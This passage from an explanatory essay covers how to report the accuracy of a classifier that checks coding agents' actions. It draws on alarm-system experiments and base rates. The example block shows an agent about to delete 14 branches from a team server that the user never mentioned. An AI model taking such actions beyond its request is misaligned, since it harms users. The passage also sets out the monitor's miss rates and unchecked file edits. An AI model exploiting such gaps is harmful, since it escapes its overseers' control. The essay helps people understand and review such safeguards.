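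A checker can also report a confidence level for each alarm. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared three alarm systems in the simulated chemical plant, with 44 students who could not check the alarms. Each system raised 68 alerts for 100 containers. One used a single kind of alarm, and the others divided the same alerts into two or three levels. The students knew the precision of each level.

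| System | Alert | Precision | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Alarm | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | Alarm | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Warning | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Alarm | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Stronger warning | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Weaker warning | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students with graded alerts made fewer wrong decisions because they repaired fewer good containers. They did not miss significantly fewer bad ones. With two levels, they ignored 40 warnings. If they chose which warnings to ignore at random, about 12 of those 40 containers were bad.

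Raising the threshold of a one-level alarm may work better. In a later experiment (*Do we really need more stages?*, 2019), Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey found that people missed the fewest events with a higher-threshold one-level alarm, even though the alarm itself missed more events than the other systems did. People apparently responded to enough of its alarms to make up for the extra misses.

Grading alerts as alarms or warnings would probably add little to Anthropic's classifier. It could raise an alarm when both stages block an action and a warning when only the fast filter flags it. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, there would be about 8,100 warnings in every 100,000 actions, and about 1 in 780 of them would be real. That is hardly more than the 1 in 1,000 chance for an action picked at random. By comparison, even the weakest warnings in the plant experiment were right 18% of the time.

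Good information also has less effect on people who trust their own judgment too much. In a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), people gave too little weight to confident AI predictions, mostly because they overrated their own information. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the uncertain cases along with its prediction, though showing them the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the work.

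### Rewriting "99.6% accurate"

Engineers choosing a checker need enough detail to estimate its errors in their own work. For Anthropic's classifier, "99.6% accurate" could become:

In tests published in March 2026, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents (95% interval 0.3% to 0.5%). It allowed about 9 of 52 real dangerous actions (17%, interval 9% to 30%) and 5.7% of 1,000 invented data leaks. The 52 actions were ones that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. Anthropic has not published how often raters agreed on the labels or how severe the missed actions were. The classifier does not examine file reads or edits inside the project. If 1 in 100 checked actions is dangerous, 68% of blocks will be correct, whether or not the user accepts them. That share falls to 17% if 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, and to 2% if 1 in 10,000 is.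 On average, the classifier will wrongly block 0.8 of every 200 harmless actions it checks.

A developer who has just seen a block needs much less. In the branch case, the message could be:

> The checker blocked this command because it would delete 14 branches from your team's server. You asked to "clean up old branches" but didn't mention the server. About one block in six prevents real harm. Check the list of branches before you allow this.

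This message gives the precision as a frequency because earlier research cited by Du, Huang and Yang found that people reason more accurately with frequencies than with probabilities. Telling developers that five blocks in six are false won't necessarily make them ignore the message, since people in the chemical-plant experiments kept checking even less precise alarms when they had time.

The developer also needs to know about misses, which produce no message. A short notice could appear when auto mode starts:

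> The checker stops about five in six dangerous actions. It doesn't check edits to your project files. Any change to a live or shared system needs your own review.

The notice leaves out the 99.98%, which could discourage that review. None of these experiments tested this wording, so a company should try it on developers before relying on it.

The "one block in six" in the message also depends on an assumed base rate of 1 in 1,000. A team could replace "one in six" with its own figure by checking whether each of 100 recent blocks was correct. If 17 were, the true share of correct blocks would probably be between 11% and 26%, which is precise enough for a prompt.
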